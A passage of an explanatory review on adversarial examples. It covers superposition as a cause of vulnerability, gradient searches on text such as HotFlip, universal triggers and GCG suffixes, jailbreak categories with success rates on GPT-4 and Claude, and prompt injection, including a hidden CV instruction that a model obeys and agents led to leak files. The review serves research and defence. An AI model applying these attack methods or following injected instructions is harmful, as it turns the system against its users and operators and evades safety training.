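Faint patterns in the data don't explain why a network responds to a particular change in the pixels. For that, some researchers look at how the network represents features internally. In this work, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the list of numbers the layer outputs. The activations h are roughly a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

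h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later layer can read feature j back by taking the dot product vⱼ·h. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the result is exactly aⱼ. But a space of m dimensions has at most m perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so some vectors are not perpendicular, and each readout includes unwanted contributions from other features, called interference.

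For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5, so the readout of feature 1 is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU each active feature appears at half its strength. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together.

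An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary data never contain. Raising features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each lowers the readout of feature 1 from 1 to 0.5, although feature 1 hasn't changed. The most damaging change of a given size moves all three features in the proportions 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Its effect is √1.5, or about 1.22, times the largest effect possible if the vectors were perpendicular. For k features spread evenly over m dimensions, this factor is √(k/m), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

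That is a modest increase for one layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can exploit interference at every layer, so the errors build up through the network. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

Interference doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, though. Suppose a classifier with the three vectors above picks the feature with the highest readout. The difference between readouts 1 and 2 is 1.5(a₁ − a₂), so the classifier always picks the strongest feature. An attacker can change the answer only by changing which feature is strongest. A classifier like this makes mistakes when a feature overlaps more with one competing class than with another.

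### The best attack on overlapping features

Stevinson and colleagues work out the best attack on a simple linear network. An encoder matrix W compresses the input x to a shorter vector h = Wx. Each class c has a vector w_c, and its score is the dot product w_c·h. An attacker who wants class k to overtake class j has to raise the difference between their scores. A change δ to the input moves h by Wδ, so the difference changes by

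(w_k − w_j)·(Wδ) = (Wᵀ(w_k − w_j))·δ.

Wᵀ is the transpose of the encoder. It carries a direction in the compressed space back to the input, giving each input coordinate a number for how far raising it would push h in that direction. Since the difference is linear in δ, the best change with an L2 budget of ε points along its gradient, as before:

δ = ε·Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)/‖Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖.

In the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, the encoder vector for class i's inputs was nearly the same as w_i. The best attack therefore changes those inputs in proportion to w_i·(w_k − w_j), even if class i is neither the original class nor the target.

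One of their examples has three classes with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). If the evidence for the classes is 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the first two classes score 0.4 and 0.5, and the network correctly picks class 2. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.1 changes the three scores to about 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03, so the network picks class 1. Class 2 still has the most evidence, so the network is wrong and the changed input is an adversarial example.

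Their main experiments use the same kind of task. The input has a block of numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest total. Anyone can recompute the totals after an attack to check whether the correct label is still the same, instead of assuming it is. The compressed layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, and the networks were more than 95% accurate. The cosine similarity between the changes PGD found and the predicted best attack was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random directions, it was about 0.

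This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient rule for a linear score, and PGD should follow it in any linear network, whether or not features overlap. In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues also caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

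Experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more convincing. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class vectors became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the first experiment changes the width of the layer relative to the number of classes, so it doesn't show how to avoid overlap when features outnumber dimensions.

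### Why shared geometry lets an attack transfer

If one network's vectors are a rotated copy of another's, the best attack is the same for both. A rotation Q turns W into QW and w_c into Qw_c, and the attack direction becomes

WᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Only the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them matter.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features occurred together in the training data and compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When features occurred independently, each network arranged its vectors differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to the other. When features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, networks learned nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred.

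The 5% result resembles Nakkiran's in that each network was vulnerable, but to different attacks. The 98% result is harder to attribute to geometry alone. In the ring, evidence for one class also helps predict its neighbours, so the networks share useful patterns in the data as well as an arrangement of vectors. The two explanations of transfer are compatible, since the data may determine which features overlap.

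### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test whether interference matters in real classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply attention to small patches of an image, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the changed pixels shifted each class score. They then compared these shifts with the ones predicted from the overlaps among the class vectors, leaving out the original and target classes. The table shows the average correlation for an attack budget of 2/255.

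| Width of the narrow layer, divided by the number of classes | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

An attack that made a truck look like a car, for instance, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the class vectors. The correlation was stronger in narrower layers, and the same trend appeared in two other kinds of image network. Some of the correlation is unavoidable. In a layer with two dimensions, any successful attack has to move h within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, so a fairly high correlation is likely even if the network has no bias towards that direction.

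The overlaps predict the form of attacks much better than their success. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten in the CIFAR-10 networks cut the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12. In a separate comparison, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity isn't what makes the networks fragile. Removing most of the overlap in the final layer also did almost nothing to protect them, whereas removing overlap in the artificial task stopped every attack. The important interference may be in earlier layers, or the images may allow easier attacks that don't depend on interference.

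Networks can also develop overlapping features without a deliberately narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of directions that a 384-dimensional layer effectively used fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79 over the same range.

They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. A network without superposition can be vulnerable for other reasons, and an attack will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

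### Compression without overlapping features

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require features to overlap, is that classifiers are fragile because they compress their input. Suppose typical images of two classes are a distance of 10 apart, and a classifier uses only 100 of 10,000 dimensions, picked at random. Within those 100 dimensions, the images are about 10 × √(100/10,000) = 1 apart. An attacker can reach the halfway point with a change of about 0.5, compared with 5 if the classifier used every dimension.

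Earlier studies had linked adversarial vulnerability to low-rank weight matrices, which pass on only a few directions of their input. Stevinson and colleagues argue that compression determines which directions an attacker can use, and that the arrangement of features determines which attack works best. In the three-class example, replacing the third vector with (0.71, 0.71) keeps the same two dimensions but makes the third class overlap equally with the first two. The best attack between those two then no longer changes the third class's inputs.

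### Does making a network robust reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is active less often, because the features interfere with each other less often. Across 30 networks, vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. Adversarial training lowered both. In the example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

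The amount of superposition didn't fully determine how vulnerable a network was. Networks became temporarily more robust when they stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, which fits Stevinson and colleagues' results. Vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error, since these small networks don't classify their inputs.

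Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so they measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active directions. The activations of more robust classifiers were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. In another test, PGD raised the average number of active directions in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

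These results show that changing a network's robustness changes a rough measure of its superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't test whether reducing superposition would make a ResNet-18 robust, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. The measure may also reflect more than superposition, since activations that vary in fewer directions would be easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped.

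Shi and colleagues raise the same concern about untested influences on this measure and cite a conflicting result. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's directions, and found that adversarial training can increase this number. It grew on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity and shrank on harder tasks or in smaller networks. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples do connect shared directions to vulnerability, but that researchers don't yet know how common the mechanism is in deep networks or whether it is necessary.

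Superposition lets a network store many features in few dimensions, so it can do the work of a much larger one. If superposition turns out to be the main cause of the vulnerability, a network would have to lose some of that advantage to become robust. The problem would then be structural for networks of a given size, though a wider network might avoid it.

### Overlapping features in language models

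None of these experiments used a language model. Ilyas and colleagues used photographs, and Nakkiran used photographs and black and white squares. The evidence on superposition comes from artificial tasks and image classifiers.

Stevinson and colleagues expect interference to matter in language models too. A model such as Llama 3 8B has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal vectors, so the vectors that score the tokens can't all be perpendicular to each other. This doesn't necessarily cause errors, as the example with three vectors 120 degrees apart shows. Larger models have more dimensions, but they probably also store more features. Stevinson and colleagues present this as a conjecture and leave open whether interference determines which attacks succeed on the largest networks.

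## How can a gradient find an attack on text, and how much does it help?

Even if overlapping internal features make a language model fragile, an attacker still has to find words that exploit the overlap. The image attacks FGSM and PGD don't carry over directly to text, because a token can't be changed slightly. Gradient attacks adapted to text use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, then test those tokens on the model. Recent experiments suggest that the testing matters more than the gradient.

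### Why the image attack fails on text

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative, and an attacker wants it to label a positive review "negative". Let L be the loss on the label "negative", which the attacker wants to lower. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The token at one position has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient of L with respect to that embedding is (2, −1).

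FGSM with a budget of 0.1 would move the embedding to (0.4, 0.6), which lowers L by about 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. But no token has that embedding. If the only other tokens are at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), each is about 0.91 from the new point, while the original token is only 0.14 away. Rounding to the nearest token therefore restores the original text.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the attacker can still choose from about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens. But no path of small steps leads from one text to another, so the attacker can't follow the gradient as PGD does.

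### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare whole replacements instead of small steps. Replacing token a with token b changes the embedding at that position from e_a to e_b. If g is the gradient of the loss at that position, the linear approximation behind FGSM gives

change in L ≈ (e_b − e_a)·g.

In the example, swapping in the first candidate changes the embedding by (−1, 0), so the estimate is (−1 × 2) + (0 × −1) = −2. The second changes it by (0, 1), which gives an estimate of −1, so the first candidate looks better for the attacker.

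Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b changes entry a from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is the derivative for entry b minus the derivative for entry a. The embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding matrix, so these derivatives are e_b·g and e_a·g, and their difference is the same formula.

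The estimate is useful because it takes little computation. One forward pass through the network computes the loss, and one backward pass computes the gradient at every position. The attacker then needs only one dot product per candidate and position. Measuring every possible swap in a 20-token review by running the network on each one would take about 2.6 million forward passes.

### Why candidates need testing

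The estimate assumes that the loss keeps falling at the same rate all the way from one token to the next. Suppose that in the example, the loss has a curvature of 5 along the first axis and none along the second. Moving a distance s towards the first candidate then changes the loss by

−2s + 2.5s².

For s = 0.01, the linear estimate of −0.02 is off by only about 1%. But a swap moves the full distance of 1, and at that distance the swap that looked best raises the loss by 0.5. The other swap lowers it by 1, as predicted. PGD reduces such errors on images by taking small steps. A word swap can't be split into small steps, so the attacker has to run the model on the altered sentence and measure the loss.

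*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same approximation to two prompts with the same meaning. The error again grows with the square of the distance between the prompts' internal vectors.

Linear estimates can work well inside a language model when the change is simpler than a token swap. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a test on eight worked solutions to maths problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The test shrank one token's internal vector at one layer and measured how much less probable the correct answer became. The median effect was within about 10% of the linear prediction. But shrinking a vector leaves its direction unchanged, while a swap replaces it with an unrelated vector, so the estimate may be much less accurate for swaps.

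Some evidence suggests that the gradient's linear approximation gets worse with distance between real tokens. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched for glitch tokens, which a model can't repeat correctly when asked. They used the gradient to estimate how uncertain each of the current token's nearest neighbours would make the model. When they enlarged the neighbourhood, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens, which they attribute to the linear approximation. However, earlier work found that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space, so searching nearby could help even if the estimates were no more accurate there.

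### Small edits to characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues first attacked a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. They combined several edits using beam search, keeping a short list of the most promising altered articles and recomputing the gradient for each one before the next edit. The attack could change at most 10% of an article's characters, and it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

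These edits rarely changed the true label. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only edits that produced strings outside the vocabulary, so that they would look like typing errors and not different words. People sorted the original articles with a median accuracy of 87.5% and the altered ones with 85.7%. The attack therefore fits the formal definition of an adversarial example well.

Whole words were harder to replace. In attacking a word-level sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a similar embedding. With one or two swaps, they changed the predicted label of only 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly.

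One suggested reason that character-level networks are more fragile than word-level ones is that they compute an embedding for any string of letters, including misspellings, so their possible inputs lie closer together. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the word-level attack also followed much stricter rules.

### One trigger for many inputs

HotFlip has to run a new search for every input. *White-to-Black* (2019) lists this as a drawback and describes training a second network on HotFlip's attacks so that it can produce new ones itself. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for what they call a universal trigger, a single short sequence of tokens that causes errors on almost any input.

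To find a trigger for film reviews, the attacker minimizes

the average over reviews x of L(trigger followed by x).

The same swap estimate works with the average gradient over a batch of reviews in place of g. Suppose the gradient at one position of the trigger is (2, −1) for one review and (−1, −1) for another, so the average is (0.5, −1). The estimates for the same candidates are now −0.5 for the first and −1 for the second. The ranking reverses because the first candidate should help the attack on one review and hurt it on the other.

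Wallace and colleagues shortlisted several tokens for each position in this way, then measured the actual loss to choose among them. They also tried PGD on the embeddings, but it took longer to reach a good trigger.

A one-word trigger reduced an LSTM classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, a three-word trigger reduced it to 29.1%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express sentiment, because a classifier may be right to change its answer when "terrible" is added to a review.

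Transformers are vulnerable too. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack with longer triggers on DistilBERT, a compact transformer.

| Length of trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| 5 tokens | 2.4% | 10% |
| 10 tokens | 0.4% | 1.6% |

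Some triggers probably work by exploiting patterns in the training data. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. Several of the most effective words were negations, and the triggers matched known biases in the dataset. A word that appears mostly with one label during training helps a model predict that label, but an attacker can add the word with a single edit. Such words resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. However, adding a negation can change what a sentence means, so the original label may be wrong for some of the altered pairs.

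Triggers for models that write text may work partly by suggesting a topic. Subhash and colleagues compared GPT-2's final-layer vectors for a trigger with those for ordinary sentences. The trigger's vectors were closest to those for the kind of text it was meant to make the model produce. This is weak evidence, because a readable word in the trigger was related to the topic and could explain the similarity. Subhash and colleagues also expected DistilBERT's attention to concentrate on the trigger tokens, but found no conclusive evidence that it did.

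### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) kept the swap estimate but changed the search. Its method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), works in rounds. On the review classifier, each round would use the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for each position the attacker controls. GCG would then pick a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, run the classifier on each altered text, and keep the swap with the lowest true loss. In the curvature example, it would reject the candidate with an estimate of −2, because that swap actually raises the loss, and accept the other.

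Zou and colleagues applied this search to safety-trained chat models and found adversarial suffixes that made them answer requests they would normally refuse.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier search that uses the same kind of gradient but picks one position first and tests replacements only there. With the same number of forward passes per round, GCG got an open chat model to produce the exact target output in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Both methods had a gradient, so the difference came from how they searched. Suppose, for example, that only two of a text's 20 positions have a useful swap. A search that picks one position at random finds no useful swap in 90% of its rounds, while a search that samples from every position is likely to include one.

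### How much the gradient contributes

How much a gradient helps depends on how rare useful swaps are, as well as on how accurate the gradient is. When useful swaps are common, testing candidates on the model can make up for a poor shortlist. Suppose 1% of all possible swaps are useful and the attacker tests 200 random ones in each round. At least one will be useful in 87% of rounds. A gradient that tripled the share of useful swaps among those tested would raise this to 99.8%, a small improvement. But if only one swap in 10,000 is useful, 200 random picks include a useful one in about 2% of rounds, and a gradient that made useful swaps 100 times as common in the shortlist would raise that to 87%.

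In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested how much the gradient helps by replacing GCG's gradient-based proposals with random tokens and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, acting as an assistant that could use tools such as email and a messaging app. The attack was a prompt injection hidden in material the assistant retrieved, and it counted as a success only if the assistant carried out the attacker's action.

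Searches with random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time, and those with gradient-based proposals about 25%. When Hofer and colleagues counted a task as broken if at least one of four separate searches succeeded, the rates were about 67% and 50%. They suggest that the loss varies so irregularly from one text to another that its slope at the current text does little to predict which swap will help.

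This comparison is good evidence that the gradient gave no large advantage in that setting, but weak evidence that random proposals are better. It covered one model and two of the study's four task groups. Each of those two groups had 20 pairs of user task and attacker's goal, so a difference of eight percentage points could easily be chance.

The random version still measured the loss for every candidate and kept the best one. Surrounding the attacker's instruction with random tokens, without any search, was much less effective. An attacker would therefore still need to compute the loss, which requires the model's probabilities for a chosen output, and someone who sees only a chatbot's replies doesn't have those.

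Hofer and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Nurlanov and colleagues (2026) found that a search without gradients could match gradient-based jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues (2025) found gradient-based methods the least effective of several ways to produce prompt injections.

In the HotFlip experiments, by contrast, the gradient attack was much more successful than an attacker who tried random character changes and checked the classifier's response. The gradient wasn't the only advantage, because the most successful version of HotFlip also used beam search, while the random attacker kept only one altered text at a time. The studies may also disagree partly because Ebrahimi and colleagues could edit only a small share of an existing article, where useful changes may have been rare, while Hofer and colleagues could fill a block of text with almost any tokens.

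An accurate gradient matters much more when the attacker can change embeddings directly than when they can only change tokens. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from a model's internal vectors, which avoids the backward pass. They used exact and predicted gradients in two attacks, ten-step PGD on embeddings and GCG on tokens. The table shows the attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

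| Model | PGD on embeddings, exact gradient | PGD on embeddings, predicted gradient | GCG on tokens, exact gradient | GCG on tokens, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 15.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 18.7% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Predicted gradients made PGD far less effective but barely affected GCG. PGD follows each predicted gradient without checking it, so errors can build up over ten steps. GCG checks every candidate against the true loss, so a bad prediction only wastes some of the tests. This fits the result with random proposals but doesn't confirm it, because a rough gradient might still produce a better shortlist than no gradient, and Ciosek and colleagues didn't test GCG with random candidates.

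Random suffixes, chosen without any search, succeeded on HarmBench 5.9% of the time against Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% against Llama-2-7B. GCG succeeded 49.4% and 17.2% of the time against the same models. Text therefore shows the same kind of gap between average and worst-case sensitivity as images do, at least for these two models. The comparison is looser than for images, though, because suffixes have no perturbation budget.

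### Attacks through embeddings and images

Before GCG, researchers couldn't tell whether safety-trained models resisted gradient attacks or the attacks were too weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing text searches, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model trained to avoid toxic output. When the attacker's tokens came after the question, ARCA made the model produce toxic words in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%.

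To find out why the attacks failed, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on a huge number of prompts until some produced a very rare next token. They then tested whether each attack could find any prompt of the same length that produced the same token. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks usually failed even when a solution existed, so their low success rates on Vicuna were weak evidence that the model was robust.

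Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. An image network converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes much as it does token embeddings. Every step from pixels to output has a derivative, so the attacker can use PGD on the pixels. On four open models, the attack produced the toxic output in 100% of cases. For one of them, LLaVA, the attack needed changes only a quarter to a third the size of those needed for the others, or even smaller. They take this as a sign that small design choices matter.

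La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's objection to tests in embedding space applies here too, because there may be no text that produces the same vectors as a successful image. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect.

GCG supported the conjecture a month later. In September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* described the discreteness of text as "only a temporary roadblock". Because the earlier searches had failed, researchers had overestimated how well the models could resist attacks on text, just as masked gradients had made some image defences look robust.

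Discreteness may still make attacks harder. In the experiments by Ciosek and colleagues, PGD on embeddings with exact gradients was more successful than GCG on all three models. The relative gap was largest on Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three, at 35.6% for PGD and 5.0% for GCG. The two attacks had different objectives and limits, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from discreteness. GCG might also do better with a longer search.

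To change embeddings directly, an attacker must control the software that runs the model, so this attack mainly threatens models with public weights. An image attack requires only a way to submit a picture, though an attacker without the weights would have to rely on transfer.

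## Why do attacks in ordinary language work, and are they the same problem?

Unlike gradient-based attacks on text, which need a model's weights, prompt-based attacks need only a chat window. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT's release, many of them in readable prose. Some jailbreaks give the model a character to play, some restrict the answer in ways that make it hard to refuse, and some encode the request or translate it into another language. Prompt injections place a command in material that the model processes for someone else. These attacks could exploit the same weakness as slightly altered photographs, even though they look very different.

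### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Developers train a chatbot to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in this training.

They call the first "competing objectives", meaning that a prompt can set the model's goals against each other. For example, text that opens with cheerful agreement rarely continues with a refusal, so a model that has begun its answer that way will probably finish answering. Suppose safety training gives a refusal log-odds of 5, which is a probability of 99.3%. If the model's other training subtracts 7 from those log-odds for a particular prompt, the probability of a refusal falls to 12%.

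The second weakness is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers less than the model can do. For example, a model may learn to read an unusual encoding from its pretraining text but not learn to refuse harmful requests written in it, because its safety training contained no such requests.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, each taken from or similar to those OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for flaws in their own models. They read every reply and counted how many requests the model answered. To test competing objectives, they compared two attacks with control versions that kept each attack's form but removed the conflict.

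| Prompt | GPT-4 answers | Claude v1.3 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Attack that calls for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control with a neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Attack that discourages typical refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control with the conditions reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request disguised by an encoding | 34% | 38% |

For the agreeable opening, the gap between 22% and 6% is only five requests, which is weak evidence on its own. The gap between 25% and 0% is eight requests and is harder to attribute to chance. In both cases the meaning of the added text mattered, since a control of similar length and form had much less effect.

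The best evidence for mismatched generalisation is that GPT-4 was easier to attack with encoded requests than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4 could read the encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of these requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't understand the request. But role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so greater capability removed some weaknesses and created others.

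Combining simple attacks made them far more effective. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, and for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked. Wei and colleagues then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't seen when designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3. Unlike an ordinary image attack, an attack that works on hundreds of unseen requests can't depend on a change tuned to each input.

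Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other types of attack still worked. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem, because the conflict between goals is part of the training objective and each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They suggest that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect, and that developers may have to introduce human values during pretraining.

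The evidence for the two causes is indirect. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they inferred the causes by looking at which attacks worked. Attacks designed around these causes can succeed even if the causes don't explain every jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the account as a prominent hypothesis and notes that the reasons for the failures are insufficiently understood.

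Neither cause requires the network to be unusually sensitive. Wei and colleagues point out that a jailbreak draws out an ability the model has, while most research on adversarial examples concerns mistakes. A model that answers an encoded request has understood it correctly but failed to refuse it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The instruction in a prompt injection may not be harmful in itself. Forwarding a file is fine when the user requests it, but it is a serious breach if the instruction came from a stranger's web page, so the model has to identify the source of an instruction.

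In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The attack resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the field's contents separately from the program's own command, so that the database never treats them as instructions.

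A language model does not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV all enter as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an outsider can trick them into using their privileges on the outsider's behalf.

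Developers mark where each piece of text comes from with role tags, such as one for the user and another for the output of a tool like a web browser. But the tags are tokens too, and they affect the output through the same layers as all the other tokens. They give the model evidence about the source of the text but don't guarantee that it will treat the text accordingly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

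In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much weight models give to the role tags. They put the same passages of web text inside each of five tags and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal vectors. Since every tag held the same text, the probe couldn't learn to recognise a role by its style.

They then applied the probe to real users' messages in four open models. When they wrapped the messages in the tag for tool output, the probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role less than 20%. Text that sounded like a user produced nearly the same internal signal as text with a user's tag.

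It is reasonable for a model to learn this, because style and tag almost always agree in its training data. An attacker can make the two disagree by copying the style. Style is therefore much like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's vectors, which may differ from what the model uses. The model could also store the true tag in a direction that the probe misses. But the probe's readings did predict behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make a software agent leak a file, the command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe's score for the command coming from the user was lowest, and 70% of the time when it was highest. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues reworded attacks that imitated the style of a trusted source, keeping the argument the same,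 and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Separating instructions from data is hard, partly because researchers don't agree on what it means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a precise definition among the open questions. For example, if a user asks an assistant to do the tasks in a colleague's email, the assistant should follow some of the instructions in it. Separation also wouldn't stop attacks that rely only on false data. An invoice with the wrong account number could misdirect a payment even if the assistant ignored every command in the document.

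### Can a prompt bring out any behaviour the model might show?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training can't protect a model from prompts if it makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

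new odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce a prompt, that prompt is evidence for the bad component and shifts the model's continuation towards it. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by e.

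| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Probability of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1 to 6,700 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 20 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% |

The odds are about even after 14 sentences because ln(1,000,000) is 13.8. If the behaviour were a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, the number of sentences would only double to about 28.

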